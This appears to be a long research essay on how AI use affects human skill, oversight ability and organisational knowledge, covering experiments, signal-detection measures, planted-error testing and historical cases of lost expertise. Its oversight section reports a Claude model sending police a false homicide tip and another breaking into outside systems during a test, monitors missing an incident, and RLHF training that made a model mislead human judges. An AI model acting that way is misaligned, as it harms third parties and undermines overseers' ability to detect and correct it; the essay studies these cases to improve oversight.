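Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with adults. They worked at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

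The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper's figure of 4.15 points works out to about 15. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to check an AI's work, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

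Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The four people who just asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. The study measured how much participants had learned by the end of the hour, and nobody retested them later to see how much they kept.

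In an early pilot, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The same problem probably affects any study of unaided skill in which researchers can't monitor participants, and it would make the measured differences between groups too small.

Such experiments may partly measure effort, as in the endoscopy case. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked adults to solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these three, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped nearly twice as many. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants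 in the AI group could pass that filter by using the AI. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the 6-point gap probably came from some mixture of missed practice and reluctance to work hard after a spell of easy answers.

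### Experiments in which people learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes pool 13 randomised experiments with their own and find that AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. On the same scale, plain GPT-4 reduced learning by 0.19 in the Turkish school. The positive results often come from studies where the AI acted as a coach, such as a tutor that worked from the course textbook (+0.34). Because the tools differ so much, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

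Their own experiment used an ordinary chatbot without special instructions. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a supervised test without AI. The control group got 56.3% of the questions right, and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Cheating may account for up to a third of the gap on the first test, because more students in the AI group broke the rules.

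The benefit seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. About half of those who used it mainly asked it to explain things, and about a third had it write for them. Those who had it write produced much better essays on the day (+0.54 standard deviations), but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without the chatbot a week later (+0.02). Those who asked for explanations had hardly any advantage at first and a modest one a week later (+0.22), though this estimate is imprecise.

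Liu and colleagues found the same split. The 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help also did worse once it was gone, and making help cheaper led them to request more of it. People chose how to use the AI in all these comparisons, so the Turkish experiment, in which the researchers chose, is better evidence that the manner of use matters.

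In a workplace study, call-centre staff stayed faster during outages of their AI assistant. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, notes that the study covered 5,172 agents but only one firm and one kind of work, and that outages are weaker evidence than a long randomised trial. He suggests that the agents learned because they saw how each customer reacted to the AI's suggestion, feedback that a student copying a solution never gets. No one has tested this explanation directly.

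### Turning a loss into a depreciation rate

To put deskilling into an account, one has to express it as a rate per year. If a stock shrinks by a constant proportion, then after t years the amount left is

K(t) = K(0) · e^(−d·t)

where d is the depreciation rate. The loss over the period is 1 − K(t)/K(0), so

d = −ln(1 − loss) / t

A loss of 20% over three months gives a rate of −ln(0.8) / 0.25 ≈ 0.89 a year. The table applies the formula to some of the results above. The rates are illustrative, and none of the researchers proposed them.

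| Comparison | Loss | Time | d per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists, from one three-month period to the next | 21% | 3 months | 0.96 |
| Polish endoscopists, from the arrival of AI to the average later examination | 21% | 1.5 months | 1.9 |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists, before and after AI | 4% | 9.6 months | 0.05 |
| American undergraduates without AI, whole test score | 12% | 1 week | 6.7 |
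| The same undergraduates, only what they had just learned | 26% | 1 week | 16 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 300. The rate for the Polish endoscopists doubles depending on the start date used. The undergraduates in the control group never used AI, but they forgot part of a 35-minute lesson. They scored 30.6% before the lesson, 56.3% after it and 49.5% a week later. Their proportional loss depends on whether it is calculated from the whole score or only the gain. An accountant who saw their rate of 16 a year without knowing its source could wrongly conclude that they would lose almost all of their education within months.

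Used as a forecast, the figure of 0.89 has similar problems. It would leave 41% of the original skill after one year and 17% after two. The Polish doctors' detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 12% after one year and about 5% after two. Nobody has observed a decline this large, and there are good reasons to expect the decline to level off.

People who use AI usually keep doing some of the work themselves. Practice adds to their skill and forgetting reduces it, so their skill should settle where the two balance. Suppose a doctor's practice falls by a quarter and she forgets quickly, at an annual rate of d = 6.4. Her skill will be 20% lower after three months, as in the simple calculation, but it will settle at 75% of its original level. If she stopped practicing and d were 0.89, her skill would fall to 41% after a year. Her loss at three months would still be 20%, so a three-month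 study cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

Forgetting also slows down over time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experiments on forgetting in 1885, memorised lists of nonsense syllables and then measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. He saved 33.7% after one day, 25.4% after six days and 21.1% after 31 days. The formula gives a rate of about 21 a year between the first day and the sixth, and about 2.7 between the sixth and the thirty-first. Recalling nonsense syllables is very different from performing a colonoscopy, but the example shows how much an early rate can overstate a later one.

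Research on trained skills gives a better base rate for work. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The loss grew with time and reached about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. People lost cognitive skills and accuracy faster than physical skills and speed, which is discouraging because AI mostly takes over cognitive work. However, these people had stopped completely, so the figure is probably closer to an upper limit for people who still practice some. It also can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the loss as a proportion of a stock, not in standard deviations.

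A test of what someone can do today can also understate how much skill they retain. Ebbinghaus could relearn a list faster than he had first learned it, even when he could no longer recite it. The accountants at AccComp had to relearn fixed asset accounting laboriously, but they already knew what a depreciation schedule was for. The cost of restoring a skill may therefore be a fairer measure of how much capital has been lost, and it will usually be less than the cost of training a beginner.

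### What jobs require

All of these studies are small or short, and none covers a whole workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that no available instrument measures learning at the scale on which people use AI. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but not at that scale, while AI companies' usage records have the scale but contain no test of learning. Surveys can reach more people, but they rely on self-reports. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), for instance, software engineers reported learning fewer programming languages when they work with AI, or learning them more superficially.

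The closest thing to national data is O*NET, a US database that draws on surveys of workers to score each occupation on roughly 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge. It scores both how important each one is to the job and what level of it the job needs. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) compares these scores in 2011 and 2025 with two measures of exposure to AI, one based on the performance of language models on benchmarks and the other on the volume of research and news about AI.

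Cantarella and colleagues found that, within an occupation, required proficiency tended to increase more for the capabilities most exposed to AI. Between occupations, total requirements fell more in those with greater exposure. A rise of 0.25 in exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a decline of 3.5 or 6.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. They interpret this as specialisation, with jobs requiring more of a few capabilities and less overall.

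O*NET describes the skills that jobs require, not the skills that workers have. If it lowers the level of mathematics an actuary needs, current actuaries still know as much mathematics as before. A requirement can also rise while the workers who have to meet it become less skilled. Because O*NET describes demand for skill, it is closer to information about the price of human capital than about its quantity. A falling requirement could still be an early sign of the disinvestment in training that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

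The link to AI is uncertain too. The benchmark data cover only 2023 to 2025, but the changes in requirements run from 2011, so many must have happened before the language models existed. When the researchers don't weight the level a job needs by importance, the increase in required proficiency also becomes much weaker, and it disappears for the measure based on research and news.

### Novices and experts

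People with long careers are still beginners at anything new, so the evidence only loosely fits the expectation that experts risk deskilling and novices risk never-skilling. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had at least seven years' experience, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on the quiz. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies could fail to learn a new technique in the same way as a trainee.

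Novices tend to gain more than experienced workers while using AI, as was the case among the Norwegian endoscopists and the call-centre agents. They don't always keep the gain. The newer agents seem to have picked up habits from stronger colleagues through the AI's suggestions, but the less experienced endoscopists showed no clear improvement after they stopped using AI.

Ability may matter as much as experience. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with better grades tended to gain more from AI than the weakest students. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that does not stop people using AI. Those whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except for programmers connected to elite contests that forbid AI. This exception is probably a selection effect, because the contests admit people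 who have acquired the skill and so screen out those who let AI do their practice for them. Strong learners may seem immune to never-skilling partly because those it harmed did not qualify. Studies of workers could miss this harm in the same way if firms stop hiring the beginners who would have been harmed.

For experienced workers who still do part of the job unaided, the studies so far are consistent with anything from no lasting loss to a loss of about a fifth within months. An accountant who needs a figure would do better to record that range than a single rate. The estimates for learners are somewhat firmer. When the AI supplied answers, learners scored about 8% to 25% lower than comparable people on tests taken soon afterwards. When it gave explanations or hints, the shortfall usually disappeared or became a gain.

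Much less is known about how long these effects last. Contractor and Reyes tested retention after a week, and they found only two other studies of AI and learning that had tested it. The Norwegian trial continued for months after the doctors stopped using AI, but it included only 13 doctors. The AccComp case covers seven years, which is closer to the period an account would have to cover, but its evidence comes from interviews. Experts and novices may differ most over such long periods. An expert who has lost a skill can relearn it faster than she first learned it, while a novice who never had it has to start from the beginning, even if both would get the same score on a test today.

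## How can the ability to oversee AI be measured?

The studies of skill loss tested what people can do without AI, but workers who delegate a task to AI often still check the result. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey in which researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI. The researchers saw effort shift from doing tasks to overseeing them, and workers who trusted the AI more said they thought less critically when they used it. But these findings rely on self-reports, and people who feel careful can still miss errors.

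Oversight ability overlaps with skill at the task but also requires other things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the system. An accountant who can still work out depreciation by hand might approve a faulty schedule because she has forty to sign that morning, or because she does not know which kinds of asset the software mishandles. She might also lack the authority to reject its figures. People can catch some errors without being able to do the task themselves, as when an editor spots an invented reference in an article she could not have written.

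### Hits, false alarms and d'

Suppose a reviewer examines a batch of AI outputs, and the people running the test know which ones contain errors. Her hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that she objects to, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she objects to. She could catch every error by objecting to everything, so the hit rate means little by itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into one index:

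d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A reviewer who objects to 84% of faulty outputs and 16% of sound ones has a d' of about 2. If she objects to both equally often, her d' is 0 and she can't tell them apart.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this index to tests in which a candidate corrects AI-assisted work. It separates d' from the reviewer's threshold, meaning how much evidence of an error she needs before she objects. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio:

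β* = (share sound / share faulty) × (value of leaving a sound output alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If the values and costs cancel out, β* is 4 when one output in five is faulty and 19 when one in twenty is. In the second case, a reviewer should object only if what she sees is at least 19 times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. A sensible reviewer therefore objects less often as the AI improves and misses a larger share of its errors, even if she is as good as ever at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the same reasoning to people who work with automatic alarms. A falling hit rate does not, then, prove automation bias, which is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies.

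An account needs d' as well as accuracy, as an invented example shows. Reviewers check 10,000 outputs a year and replace each one they object to. This corrects the output if it was faulty but spoils it if it was sound.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI outputs | 2,000 | 500 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors missed | 400 | 350 |
| Sound outputs spoiled | 400 | 95 |
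| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy of people and AI together | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| d' | 2.49 | 1.80 |

The team becomes more accurate because the AI improves, even though the people get worse at checking it. Part of the fall in the hit rate is reasonable. If d' had stayed at 2.49 while the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the reviewers would have caught 56% of errors. The rest of the drop, from 56% to 30%, is a loss of oversight ability.

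That loss has little effect until the AI starts failing more often. Suppose a change in the law makes a fifth of its outputs faulty again. If the reviewers kept their year 5 habits, the team's accuracy would be about 85%. If they realised what had happened and went back to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would be about 87%, still well below the 92% they achieved in year 1.

### People checking AI output

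In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

The table adds a rough d', which the researchers did not calculate. A correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, and an incorrect rating despite a right suggestion counts as a false alarm.

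| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Rough d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

On this measure, the least experienced radiologists could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones at all. The true values are probably higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating, which counts as a miss in the table. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the study doesn't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

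Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

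Both experiments tested people only once, so they show how well people check but not whether their checking has deteriorated. Measuring deterioration requires repeating the test, and if the AI has changed in the meantime, people may do worse because its mistakes are harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, using answers from before and after the model's developers trained it on human approval. The training made the model more convincing but not more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

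The people in that experiment had lost no skill, but the errors had become harder to see. An accountant who tested reviewers only on the newest system's output would mistake this for depreciation of human capital. She could avoid this by also testing them on a fixed set of old cases. The old cases would show whether the reviewers had changed, and current cases would show whether they could still oversee the system they have. If scores held steady on the old cases but fell on the current ones, the reviewers' skill would be intact but out of date.

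It also helps if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates d' from cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, counting acceptance of correct advice as a hit and of incorrect advice as a false alarm. It also finds that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy. A hospital that asked its doctors for an independent first reading would get a measure of their oversight and give them some practice, but would lose some of the time AI was meant to save.

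### Pilots who have to take over

A high d' shows that people notice errors, but not that they can diagnose the cause or do the work themselves if they have to switch the system off. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists taking over manual control as one of the things overseers do, and aviation has the longest experience of testing whether people can do it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure of the next navigational step, and some did not recognise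 that an instrument had broken.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively supervise the automation. If so, oversight can serve as practice. But the study was small and did not follow pilots over time, and less capable pilots may simply be more prone to mind-wandering.

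Hand-flying can also suffer from disuse. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested 66 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their handling was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. For work that people delegate to today's AI, the result on cognitive skills matters more, because lawyers and accountants have no equivalent of the physical skill that the 747 pilots retained. They also lack the regular simulator checks that airline pilots must pass. An organisation could run a similar check by switching off its AI on a chosen day and recording how quickly and how well its staff restore normal service.

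### Planting errors on purpose

Measuring a hit rate requires errors that somebody already knows about. Airport security uses an equivalent method called threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. The software then notifies her that the threat was fictitious if she reported it, or that she missed it if she didn't. The system logs both outcomes, which gives the airport a running measure of detection during ordinary work. Screeners also get practice at finding objects that they might otherwise not see for years.

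People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory version of baggage screening that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group found that most of this increase came from a shift in threshold, as people who seldom found a target became less willing to report one. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items, measured by d', changed little. Planting test threats counteracts this shift by making threats more common, but the hit rate an airport records may then be higher than it would be without the test.

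A company could plant errors in AI output in the same way, provided that it removed them before anyone acted on them. This is harder than at an airport, because guns look much the same every year, while a new AI model may make different errors from the last one. If a company plants only invented case citations, its lawyers will get good at finding those but may still miss other errors. False alarms are also harder to identify, because airport staff can open a suspicious bag, while someone has to investigate whether an AI's legal advice was sound.

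The other constraint is the number of planted errors. With only a few, a reviewer may well catch them all, and z is infinite for a rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual remedy, which is to add half a case to the catches and half to the misses, so that five catches out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. This allows z to be calculated, but five cases still provide little information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, a tester needs about 290 planted errors before and 290 after. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, one in a hundred of them planted, would take more than two years to see 290. Twenty such reviewers would together see that many in about six weeks. Planted errors can therefore track a department's hit rate within a year, but one person sees too few of them to be graded.

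### How long errors go unnoticed

A second indicator of oversight is the time between an AI system's mistake and its discovery. Catching an error after three months still counts as a success in a reviewer's hit rate, though the damage may be done by then.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, includes several such cases. In one, the company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade actions such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms.

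CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police had not known about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An ordinary spam filter had prevented the harm, and no one at either organisation had noticed the error in July. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to report it. An account should record these separately, because better monitoring would shorten only the first.

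Another case took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic found out in August. The company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed a set of them, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found no further incidents as severe.

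The August discovery shows how misleading an average delay can be. By looking harder, Anthropic found a seven-month-old incident, which raised the average delay of its known incidents and made its record look worse than if it had stopped looking. The average also leaves out errors that nobody has found. Statistical methods for studying survival times can account for cases that are still open, but only if someone knows those cases exist. Planted errors solve this problem too, since the tester knows when each one began and can count those still undetected after, say, 90 days.

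No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so much of the oversight was AI checking AI. Planted errors can also test the AI checkers. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the known incidents, those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying one. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. The people in charge still need to find out what their monitors miss, which takes less reading than going through the transcripts but more knowledge of how AI systems fail.

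### The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest case against worrying about human checking comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to finish it. A day after its release, experts announced that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,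 2026).

If people were tested on whether they could find a planted error in those 17 million lines, their d' would be about zero. This would hardly matter, because the program that checks Lean proofs does that job better than any person. People had to make sure that the program had checked the right thing.

The main risk is that the formal statement does not mean what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The Lean version states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed but would reject any attempted proof, so this slip is harmless. A slip that made the statement true but much easier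 to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had dealt with this risk in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement they proved. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in the new proof exactly matched the vetted statement.

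The checking program could also be faulty, and Lean had recently had a bug of that kind, so someone had to know that a single checker was not enough. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the proof through checkers that other people had written independently, and confirmed that it assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The risk in relying on that tool is limited, because dozens of people also compiled the proof for themselves, and two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

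Other results are less well prepared. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The presence of Lean code therefore does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions its statement depends on fill about 5,600 lines. When the post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the proof had succeeded, since a badly misdefined version would probably have been false.

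Mathematicians therefore still need to understand what a theorem should say, and this skill could be measured like any other kind of oversight. A tester could mix faithful formal statements with subtly wrong ones, such as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, and calculate each mathematician's d'. Few other fields could leave the rest of the checking to a machine. Mathematicians can because they can agree in advance on an exact statement of what success means, and a machine can then check whether the proof achieves it. Anthropic had no such statement of what its model should do on a stranger's website, and its written instructions turned out to have a gap.

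## How do organisations lose what they know?

A department could fail to do its job without AI even if everyone in it could pass a test of unaided skill, because some of what an organisation knows lies in how its members work together. In a 1995 study, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble radios, either alone or in small groups. A week later, groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. People who trained together had learned who was good at which part of the job.

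Organisations also depend on routines, such as the steps by which a bank approves a loan, and on records of what they did and why. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) uses "institutional memory" for the knowledge of how an organisation's systems evolved and why they work as they do. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives the example of investment banking. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting an anomaly take judgement, which junior bankers learn by working beside senior ones.

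Delegating work to AI could improve an organisation's records, because software can log every step it takes. It is probably worse for tacit knowledge and for knowing who knows what. A new employee who asks an AI system a question may get a good answer, but she doesn't learn which colleague could have given it, and that colleague doesn't learn what newcomers are struggling with.

### Organisational forgetting

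Aircraft makers have known since the 1930s that each plane of a given type tends to take fewer hours of labour than the one before. The usual explanation was that experience grows with the total number built, a number that can never fall. Argote and colleagues let experience fade as well:

Eₜ = λ·Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ

E is the organisation's stock of experience, q is current output, and λ is the share of last month's experience that survives. Labour then depends on experience:

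hours per unit = A·E^(−b)

where A and b are positive constants. This is the ordinary arithmetic of a capital stock, with output as the investment. If λ = 1, nothing is forgotten and E is simply everything the organisation has ever made.

Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner fell from about 40 aircraft a year in the mid-1970s to about 10 a few years later. The labour needed for each aircraft rose, although under a standard learning curve it would have fallen. The estimates in Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) imply that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, or 39% a year. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to the next.

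Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) found a far faster loss in the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Their estimates suggest that a yard kept about three quarters of its experience from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% of it after a year.

Later research casts doubt on these rates. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) uses primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. It finds much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* uses data from inside a firm to argue that other researchers may have mistaken the effects of factors they could not observe for forgetting.

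Strikes offer another test, because production workers stop practising all at once. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a comparison of costs before and after strikes on two aircraft lines, one of them the L-1011. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. But the strikes were much shorter than Lockheed's slump, which lasted for years, and supervisors and managers kept the line going during them. The result therefore shows that an organisation can cope when its workers are out of practice but its managers are not. If a firm delegates the work to AI, both groups may fall out of practice.

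Organisations can lose knowledge because people leave or because those who stay lose their skills. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* uses data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate these two causes, and finds that turnover mattered about twice as much as skill decay. If that holds elsewhere, testing current employees would miss most of the loss, because most of the lost knowledge left with former employees.

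The equation needs a change before it can describe AI delegation. At Lockheed, output was a fair measure of practice because people built every aircraft. If an AI system does a share a of the work, people get practice only from the rest:

Eₜ = λ·Eₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·qₜ

Suppose a firm doubles its output and gives 80% of the work to AI. Its people now do 40% as much work as before, so their experience will eventually settle 60% below its old level. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, it would fall 23% in the first year. An analyst who kept using total output for q would expect experience to double. The extended equation is an illustration. Nobody has estimated it, and it treats all human work as equally instructive. If AI takes the routine cases and leaves the difficult ones, people may learn more from each case they handle.

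### Lost knowledge in nuclear weapons and submarines

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied how the bomb spread between countries. British scientists had worked on the wartime Manhattan Project, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb, nearly twice as long as the original project. Britain had far less money and industry for the work, so missing knowledge can't explain the whole difference. The American designers relied heavily on computer simulations, but said that knowing how far to trust the results took judgement, which they had developed partly through test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but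 qualified sense be "uninvented".

In the 2000s the US government needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for an ageing warhead. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that problems with Fogbank had cost an extra $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. Staff eventually found that the material needed an impurity that the old process had introduced and modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known this either, so keeping the process running would have saved the recipe, but better interviews with retiring staff would not.

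Restarting a whole industry can be slow and expensive, as Britain's Astute submarines show. Britain had not designed a new class of submarine since the 1980s, and the workforce at the Barrow shipyard had shrunk from about 13,000 to about 3,000. The Ministry of Defence ordered the first three boats in 1997. By 2009, they were 57 months late and £1.35 billion (53%) over the approved cost, according to the National Audit Office.

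*Learning from Experience*, by John Schank and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2011), attributes much, but not all, of the trouble to lost expertise. The shipyard was also learning to use new design software, and both sides had been too optimistic about the price. The ministry had reduced its own technical staff and left more of the supervision to the contractor, so it was slow to see how badly the work was going. Britain's recovery depended on engineers from Electric Boat, an American shipbuilder that had kept its expertise by continuing to design and build submarines.

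In these cases, knowledge disappeared because work stopped and people left, not because anyone delegated the work to AI. Everybody could see that no submarines were being designed. A firm that delegates a job to AI still gets the product, so it has less reason to notice that its people could no longer make it. But it also has a working process to study, which the Fogbank team did not, and it may never need to do the job by hand. The cases are better evidence of what it costs to recover lost knowledge than of how often firms will lose it to AI. Even those costs are unlikely to be typical, because the cases are famous for having gone wrong.

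### Ide's model of experts and novices

If turnover causes most forgetting, an organisation's knowledge depends largely on whether newcomers learn from experienced staff before they leave. Ide's model examines how automation affects this. People live for two periods, the first as novices and the second as experts. An expert with skill q has to get N routine tasks done. Machines can do I of them, and they do them better than novices (their productivity is m, and a novice's is h, with m > h). Her output is

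q · m^I · h^(N−I)

In the model, she hires N − I novices for the remaining tasks, and N − I must be greater than one. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as the expert.

Since each working expert takes more than one novice, there are not enough novices for everyone. The least skilled experts hire nobody and pass nothing on. The best ones each train several successors, so average skill rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output grows in each generation by the factor

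1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional skill is more common.

Now suppose that machines become able to do a further Δ tasks. After t generations, output relative to what it would have been is

(m/h)^Δ · (1 − Δ/(N−I))^(−(1−θ)) · (1 − Δ/(N−I))^(θt)

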